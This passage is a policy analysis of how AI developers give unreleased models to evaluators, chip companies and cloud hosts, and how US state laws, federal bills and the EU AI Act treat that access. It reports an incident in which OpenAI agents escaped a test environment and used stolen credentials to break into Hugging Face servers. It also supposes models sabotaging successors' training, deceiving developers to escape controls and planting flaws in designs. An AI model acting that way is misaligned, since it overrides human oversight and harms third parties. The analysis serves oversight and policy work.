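Hurel and colleagues assign most of the procedural and contractual controls jointly to the developer and the evaluator. One of these controls requires an evaluator who discovers a dangerous dual-use capability in a model to tell the developer within a set number of hours. That is sensible, because the developer can act on it. But if the contract forbids the evaluator to tell anyone else, the developer alone decides whether a government or the public hears of the danger.

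### Where a chip company would fall

Neither scheme was meant for commercial partners. Hurel and colleagues limit theirs to evaluation companies and independent researchers, and Charnock and colleagues write only about tests for dangerous capabilities. The hypothetical case of Maya, the chip engineer, shows what happens when a developer applies the schemes to commercial partners anyway.

Maya sends prompts and reads answers, so her access to the model is black-box and looks like AL1. But to make the model run faster, she may need to know how its servers are set up, which Hurel and colleagues place at AL2 or AL3. Her work could also go on for years. If she can reach the servers, the infrastructure column fits her better than the evaluator column. Its highest ratings are for stolen logins and access that continues too long, because this kind of access is the hardest to detect and revoke. A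 developer that applied an evaluator's controls to her only because she uses an interface would be guarding against the wrong risks.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend deeper access for more capable models because those models need better tests. That reason doesn't apply to her, and a model being more dangerous is, if anything, a reason to give a chip company less access. The safeguards fit her case much better than the access levels do, since expiring accounts and activity logs work the same way whatever the recipient's purpose.

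### What embedded evaluators may say

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set conditions for such arrangements. Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and gave no terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026).

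Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors.

The non-profit Transluce has published the terms of one of these agreements in some detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December and review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff and provides their devices, workspace and computing power. Transluce takes no payment.

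Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction matters more, because outsiders can test a released model themselves to some extent but have no other way to learn about an internal one. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

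Apollo Research has similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI declined. The right to disclose such limits is valuable because it helps readers avoid trusting a report too much when OpenAI has withheld something, but it doesn't tell them what is missing.

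Nobody outside OpenAI seems to think this is the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. Mowshowitz also agrees, though he welcomes the programme and notes that OpenAI started it voluntarily. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo couldn't reach a conclusion.

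"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees don't all have the same access. Only some of Anthropic's staff see its unredacted Risk Reports, and developers restrict who can use model versions without safeguards. An evaluator with the same access as an average salesperson would meet the standard but learn very little.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. To Mowshowitz this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". Goodfire and METR differ in whom they report to, but the purpose test doesn't distinguish between them because both help to develop or evaluate the models.

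An evaluator therefore needs to be an insider for security purposes but an outsider when it reports its findings. Background checks, logging and a duty to protect the weights are as reasonable for METR's staff as for OpenAI's. An employee might accept a duty to keep quiet about the company's failings, but the same duty would defeat the purpose of METR's evaluations. A contract can keep specific secrets confidential, such as training methods or a working jailbreak, while leaving the evaluator free to state its conclusions.

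### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whether a recipient of access counts as an insider also affects what employees can tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

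ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI didn't give specifics or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

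Korbak did, and he said that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

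The other two gave different accounts. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. (Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its purpose as a risk with evaluators, but it evidently happens with employees too.)

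The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, and the only account of what it told Korbak is his own. Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share something the company hasn't cleared. That would be an easy mistake to make if the rules were changing during the investigation.

Korbak needed to know which subjects he could discuss and with whom, and who could approve an exception. Deciding whether METR was an insider wouldn't have helped him much. He might have thought he could tell METR anything if it was an insider, and he could hardly have done his job if it wasn't. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

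OpenAI's November agreements partly address this. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against errors and may reassure employees that a stray remark won't turn up in a public report. But it doesn't specify what employees are allowed to say. The three researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff whatever their contracts provide, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing all three.

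### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government directed CAISI to focus more on national security, including by studying possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

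The institutes have sometimes had deeper access than private evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let the institutes examine several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and gave them details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. But AISI was one of the testers that got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Government testers are bound by law as well as by any agreement between their institute and the developer. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by loss of their job and up to a year in prison. British civil servants owe a duty of confidence, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures criminal, such as those that damage defence. Freedom of information laws in both countries have exemptions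 that can protect a company's commercial secrets. Their legal duties make government testers insiders under the duty test even if they never sign anything with the developer.

Government testers don't depend on developers for money, which gives them an advantage over some private evaluators. But as long as testing is voluntary, they depend on developers for access, and an institute that published harsh findings might get the next model later, or not at all. A draft bill in the US Congress would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Governments also have their own uses for what they learn. An intelligence agency might rather exploit a weakness in a model than have the developer fix it. Hurel and colleagues left government regulators out of their framework, so the matrix has no ratings for this risk.

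### Whether outsiders should have the same models as staff

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that trusted evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't test through an interface. And models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave otherwise.

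The Hugging Face incident supports the first point. According to Apollo, it arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Evaluators who ask only for the models that staff use are asking for less than the full access staff have. An evaluator with the newest internal model would not need to read anyone's email to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. To find out whether the company would notice such an attack, the evaluator would also need to see logs and documents and talk to staff. A developer worried about its secrets could share only the models at first, and the public would at least learn what the newest models can do, if the evaluator could publish the results.

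The main objection is security. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators are also targets, and an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is more attractive to attackers than others of its size. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

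The reply is that evaluators can use the same models without taking anything away. Meta handed over the weights, but OpenAI's embedded assessors work on its premises, and Transluce's will use devices that OpenAI provides. Apollo is sending six people to a company with thousands of employees, so they should add little to the risk of theft if OpenAI screens and monitors them as it does its own staff. This is a good answer as far as the models are concerned.

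It works less well for what evaluators remember, especially since people in this field move between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at AISI. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can keep an evaluator from taking what they have learned straight to a competitor, but it also makes the job less attractive, and someone may have to pay the evaluator to wait. METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, could probably afford that. A smaller group might have to ask the developer for the money, which would make it less independent of the company it was checking.

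## California, New York and federal rules in the United States

Under California law, a developer can let METR test an unreleased model without publishing a report on it, but has to publish one if it gives the same model to a chip company that wants help designing its own products. New York will apply the same rule from 1 January 2027. Both states have in effect adopted the purpose test, because under their laws sharing a model doesn't count as deployment if the main aim is to develop or evaluate it.

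California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and extensive amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely tracks California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

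Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model trained with less computation falls outside them, however capable it is. Most of the duties, and all of the penalties for breaking them, apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained such a model and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous year. Neither law imposes duties on a company merely because it receives a model.

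### What counts as deployment

Under section 22757.11(e) of California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ..." (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The only exception is sharing with "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Section 1420(5) of New York's law has the same definition and exception (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026).

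California's definition of deployment is much broader than the everyday idea of a release. It covers giving a model to a single recipient, even if the model isn't on sale or open to the public. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos Preview in California's sense when it gave the model to about 50 organisations to fix their own software, provided the model was above the computing threshold.

An earlier version of the New York bill defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, and that definition is still on the New York State Senate's website. Under that wording, it would have mattered much less whether a chip company's engineers were insiders, because their use of the model would have been deployment either way.

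The exception makes sense because, without it, a developer would have to publish its risk assessments before giving METR access, and so could not include METR's results. The exception also covers contractors who label data or help to train a model. But neither law defines "third party", "developing", "evaluating" or "internal use", and several hard cases depend on what those terms mean.

### What developers must report

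The table lists the main duties and their section numbers. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the original RAISE Act.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a model | Before or at the same time as deployment: 22757.12(c) | The same: 1421(3) |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses: 22757.12(d) | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to: 1422(2) |
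| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery: 22757.13(c) | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred: 1422(3) |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years: 1428 |
| Whistleblower protection | Labor Code 1107 to 1107.2 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation: 22757.15 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones: 1427 |

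Section 1425 also limits New York's law to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The state opened its register in November, and its attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In both states a large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models as well as deployment. For example, it must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". New York requires the framework to be more detailed than California does.

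The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". A developer therefore has to address theft by a cloud company's technicians, whether or not it calls them insiders. However, the laws don't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could meet this requirement by accurately describing mediocre security.

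A developer can be fined for not following its published framework. In the 2025 dispute over Anthropic's footnote, the meaning of "insider" determined whether the company had kept a voluntary promise. If a developer put the same footnote in its legally required framework, a court might have to decide what the word meant.

### A chip company under both laws

Suppose a large developer gives an unreleased model to the hypothetical chip company where Maya works. From 1 February 2027, her team tunes the model to run well on a new chip. From 1 June, the team uses the model to design the company's next products. The model is above the computing threshold, and some of the machines running it are in Albany, so both California's and New York's laws apply.

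| Use | Status | Public report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's team tunes the model for new hardware | Probably not deployment; unclear whether it is internal use | Probably not due | Unclear whether it must cover her team |
| Maya's team designs its own company's products | Deployment | Due by 1 June | Covers the developer's own use, not her team's |
| The developer's staff run the model and send her the designs | Internal use | Not due | Covers this use |
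| A cloud company only hosts the weights for the developer | Probably not deployment | Probably not due | Covers the developer's own use on the host's machines |

The tuning fits the general definition of deployment because the chip company is a third party using the model. But the exceptions in California's section 22757.11(e)(2) and New York's section 1420(5)(b) should apply, because making a model run on new hardware is an ordinary part of developing it. A strict reader could still argue that development ends when training does.

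The exception also refers to developing "the frontier model", which presumably means the model being shared. The exception would fit less well if Maya's team used that model as a programming assistant to speed up a different one, and worse still if the team were using it to write a software library that the chip company planned to give to all its customers.

If the exception applies, the developer doesn't have to publish a report on 1 February. But the exception doesn't make the tuning internal use. The laws define deployment without classifying everything else as internal, and in ordinary English, work by another company's staff is external. The developer must send both states summaries of its assessments of risk from "internal use of its frontier models", but it could plausibly leave out the work of Maya's team. That work would then be neither deployment nor internal use, and no regular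 report would cover it.

A cautious developer would include the tuning in its summaries anyway, because the tuning creates many of the same risks as use by its own staff. The summaries are confidential, so the developer would lose little by including it.

Product design is an easier case because it doesn't involve developing or evaluating the model. The developer therefore deploys the model on 1 June and must publish its report by then, under California's section 22757.12(c) and New York's section 1421(3). The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement.

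The developer might not welcome this, because its competitors would learn from the report that the model exists. It can redact trade secrets, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to name the chip company or disclose how many outsiders have access. If a second chip company got the same model in July, the developer probably wouldn't have to report again, since the duty covers only new or substantially modified models.

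The change from tuning to product design may be gradual. By April, a third of the team's requests might concern products. The exception depends on the "primary" purpose, so some other use doesn't end it. The laws don't specify how to determine which purpose is primary, or whose purpose counts, the developer's in sharing the model or the recipient's in using it. If the developer shared the model only for tuning and Maya's manager quietly used it for other work, the developer could reasonably argue that it hadn't deployed the model. That argument would be much weaker if the developer noticed the product work in its logs and left the access in place.

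A developer could also abuse the exception by describing a commercial trial as an evaluation, since nearly every early customer gives some feedback. The word "primary" should rule out the worst cases, but a regulator cannot object to a trial it doesn't know about, and neither law requires a list of recipients.

Finally, Maya's company might get only the model's outputs, as AMD may have from OpenAI. In that case the developer hasn't made the model available to anyone, so it doesn't have to publish a report, however much the chip company gains. It still has to include the work in its confidential summaries if it has assessed the risks.

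### Companies that only hold the weights

Hosting is harder to classify because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for "copying". A cloud company that runs a model for a developer has to copy the weights from one machine to another, so hosting might count as deployment if the definition is read literally.

The better reading is that the developer hasn't deployed the model, because the host handles the weights on the developer's behalf and gets no right to use the model. The definition of catastrophic risk in both laws gives this reading some support, since it lists "development, storage, use, or deployment". If storing a model with someone else were always deployment, there would be less reason to list storage separately.

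The literal reading also has an odd result. The exception would cover a developer while it trained a model in a rented data centre, since training is clearly development. But once the developer's own employees began using the finished model for ordinary office work on the same machines, the developer would count as having deployed it to the cloud company.

When a developer's staff use a model that runs on a host's machines, the use is still internal, so the developer's duties for internal use continue. If the host is allowed to use the model for its own purposes or offer it to its customers, that is deployment, even if the weights haven't moved.

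The location of the servers can also affect which state's law applies. If a developer in San Francisco runs an unreleased model in a data centre in Buffalo, the model is operating partly in New York, so the RAISE Act applies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have used a different boundary. It defined deployment as releasing a model, or providing access to it, "outside the custody of the developer" (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Because that wording puts more emphasis on who holds the model, it is easier to argue that handing the weights to a host is deployment, though a developer could reply that it keeps legal control of them.

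### Incidents at a recipient

Both states require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". These are unauthorised access to weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. (The last doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.)

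The duty covers any such incident "pertaining to" the developer's models, including incidents outside the developer's own systems. If someone stole the weights from a host and used them to injure people, the developer would have to report it. Only the developer has this duty. The host may report the incident as a member of the public, but neither law requires it to tell the developer.

This can cause long delays. Suppose a host discovers the theft on 1 March 2027, after people have been hurt, but doesn't tell the developer until 20 March. The developer then has until 23 March to report to New York and until 4 April to report to California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If the developer never learns of the theft, from the host or otherwise, neither deadline starts to run. A developer that wants to know sooner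 has to require notification in its contract with the host.

The definition leaves out the incidents that recipients are most likely to have. The people who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems in April took no weights, as far as anyone has reported, and nobody seems to have been hurt. Even if a technician stole the weights and sold them to a criminal gang, the theft wouldn't be reportable until someone was injured or a catastrophic risk led to harm, by which point a warning would be much less useful.

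Governor Hochul did consider models in other companies' hands. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its report when an "unaffiliated third party" has modified the model. The incident-reporting section of the amending bill doesn't include that wording. The bill does allow a large developer to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, which may help the developer in court but doesn't give the state any more information.

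### Whistleblowers at a recipient

California protects "covered employees", which section 1107 of its Labor Code defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from telling certain people about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company.

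The definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. An evaluator at Apollo Research is an employee, and her job is to assess risks of this kind, so on a literal reading she might be covered. If so, a developer couldn't use its agreement with Apollo to stop her from going to the attorney general. This reading would give embedded evaluators valuable protection, but a court might well reject it because other parts of the law assume that the developer is the employer. For example, one provision preserves the developer's right to discipline or terminate a covered employee for unrelated conduct.

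Maya has a weaker claim. Her job is to make chips, not to manage the risk of disasters, so she probably wouldn't be covered even if she worked for the developer. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects a wider range of employees than SB 53 does.

The section protects covered employees only when they speak to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or other covered employees with authority to deal with the problem. A researcher at OpenAI who told an outside evaluator such as METR about a danger would not usually be protected by this section, unless a court accepted that METR's staff were covered employees with authority to investigate. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

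### Gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper studied how American and European rules from 2025 deal with models that a company uses only internally, and found three gaps.

The rules are often unclear about which internal uses they cover. California's and New York's are more explicit than most, but neither state defines using a model "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on its work. If twenty people at a chip company used an unreleased model more than two thousand of the developer's own staff did, it would be unclear whether that use was extensive, or even internal.

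The second gap is that internal models change faster than developers have to report on them. Customers want a stable product, but a company can retrain its internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new before the next quarterly summary.

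Regulators know little about what happens inside a developer. They receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and can't independently check the summaries. New York's register will list developers but not the models they use internally. California doesn't have a register.

Sharing a model with a chip company narrows this last gap a little, because people outside the developer then know that the model exists and roughly what it can do. But they have usually promised to keep it secret, and neither California nor New York clearly protects them if they report a danger, so the public may learn no more than if the developer had not shared the model.

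Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it has fewer safeguards than usual. Another option is to require an assessment once the total computing power spent running the model reaches a limit. A computing limit is easier to check but may not track the risk closely. It would also suit shared models, because it could count a chip company's use in the same way as the developer's, and nobody would have to decide which use was internal.

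### Reporting by task

Charnock and colleagues prefer a definition of internal deployment based on a developer's own use of a model for "privileged tasks", which include AI research, machine learning engineering, model evaluation and safety research. This definition would close part of the gap in Maya's case.

If the state laws used this definition, the developer would have to publish a report when Maya's team starts designing products in June, and it would still have to report on its own privileged use. The definition also separates Maya's two jobs fairly well, since tuning the model resembles machine learning engineering and designing the chip company's products doesn't. But the definition applies only if the developer also uses the model internally.

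Charnock and colleagues also list what developers should disclose about these models, including which tasks a model performs, how long it works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the developer has tested its safeguards. They suggest publishing only high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They propose updating benchmark scores after each major change to a model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

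One item on the list is who has access, and they suggest giving the approximate number of employees, their seniority and any access tiers. That would leave out Maya and the rest of her team. A small change, adding the number of outside users, their employers and the purpose of their access, would give regulators the information they need to apply the exception in the state laws.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published a guide to writing these reports, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In it, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues set out a single format that should satisfy California, New York and the European Union's code of practice. They recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why this is safe. In many cases, this report would come sooner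 than a quarterly summary. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

The guide treats insider threats as a separate topic. Maheshwari and colleagues intend most of the information about these threats for regulators only, which is sensible because a public account of who can reach a model and how the company watches them would help an attacker. But the information would be incomplete if a developer counted only its employees as insiders. The access test is better for this purpose because a chip engineer's stolen login is as useful to a thief as that of an employee with the same permissions.

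### Bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to work out whether it had deployed a model under California and New York law.

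The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The definition of "deploy" in its July version (*The FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) begins much like California's, with making a model available to a third party, but adds that this must be "in interstate or foreign commerce". Giving a model to a chip company for its own products would very likely count as deployment. That version was stricter on incidents than the state laws, because unauthorised access to the weights counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A theft from a cloud host would have been reportable at once.

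The July bill would also have allowed the Commerce Secretary to restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A chip company's tuning work would almost certainly count as development if it didn't count as deployment or internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would have overridden state safeguards. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

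Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on recipients would depend largely on what counts as a release. If giving a model to one chip company counted, the developer would need approval before Maya's team began its product work. If only a public launch counted, the developer could share the model with dozens of large companies before getting approval. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check models, and those organisations would need privileged access too.

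The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Whether Maya was closer to an employee or a customer would then matter much less, because the government would already have tested the model by the time the developer's own staff deployed it. Hashim and colleagues stress the delay as a weakness, since most of the bill's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

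SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model secretly put a flaw in a chip design, the chip company might sue as a third party, and the developer might reply that the company had chosen to use an experimental model. A final bill would need to specify whether recipients of a model can sue, or only people who had nothing to do with it.

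### The White House accord

The federal government has reached a voluntary agreement with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

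The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The standards could matter a great deal to recipients such as data-labelling contractors and chip engineers. A control on "internal" access would leave them out if it covered only employees, but include them if it covered everyone with access to an unreleased model. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose the narrower version might face criticism but probably not a fine, unless it had put the wider version in its framework under state law.

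The auditors will also receive access. If they test models, California's exception for evaluation should apply, so giving them access won't count as deployment. Some may only inspect access lists, contracts and security records, but they would still learn where a developer's defences were weak, which would make them insiders under CISA's definition.

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Google hosts other developers' models as well as training its own, and Nvidia had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing, so the accord includes some companies that receive access to other developers' models. It doesn't include Amazon and Microsoft, which also host Claude, or AMD and Broadcom. A developer that wants the same controls at those four companies must negotiate them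 by contract.

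## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding in every member state, doesn't use the word "insider". Whether the Act covers a model depends mainly on whether the developer has supplied the model on the European market. Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer, so a chip company or an evaluator that only receives a model has few duties. A separate code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, deals with insiders.

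### The Act's categories

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a "general-purpose AI model". A system, such as the ChatGPT app, combines a model with other software so that people can use it.

| Category | Meaning | Article | Effect on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying a model or system to the Union market, for use or distribution, as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free | 3(10) | Only the first such supply starts the duties |
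| Placing on the market | Making a model or system available on the Union market for the first time | 3(9) | Starts the duties in Articles 53 to 55 |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for first use, either to a user or for the provider's own use in the Union | 3(11) | None directly, because the definition covers only systems |
| Scientific research | Developing a model or system, and putting it into service, solely for scientific research and development | 2(6) | The Act doesn't apply |
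| Work before release | Research, testing or development before a model or system is on the market or in service | 2(8) | The Act doesn't apply yet |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers based outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

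Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in California and New York. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

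### Whether internal use counts

On a literal reading of the Act, a developer's staff in Dublin could use an unreleased model every day for years without triggering the duties for models, as long as nobody outside the company had access to it. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place models on the market, and to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service. Only the definition of putting into service includes "own use", and that definition covers systems, not models.

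Article 3(63) supports this reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural loophole and notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers most internal use. He notes that developers seldom use a bare model. To do useful work, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, and these make it part of a system. When staff in the Union start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, when a provider builds its own model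 into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, the duties for models begin when staff in the Union start using the system.

Pistillo adds that, on the literal reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are more capable and more dangerous. He also considers the more direct argument that using a model in one's own business is already a kind of market supply, but he concedes that this would nearly erase the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

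The argument from Recital 97 is good, but the same recital contains the best reply to it. It excludes a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence only in a footnote. A recital also can't override an article, which is why Pistillo himself sets aside a different recital, on research. He can answer that Recital 97 merely explains what "placing on the market" means, but a developer would say that it stretches those words to cover a model that was never put on a market.

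The Commission takes a position in between. In its view, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. If the Dublin staff only use the model to summarise their meetings, the duties probably don't begin. If they use it to write code for a product they sell in Europe, the duties may well begin, depending on what "essential" means.

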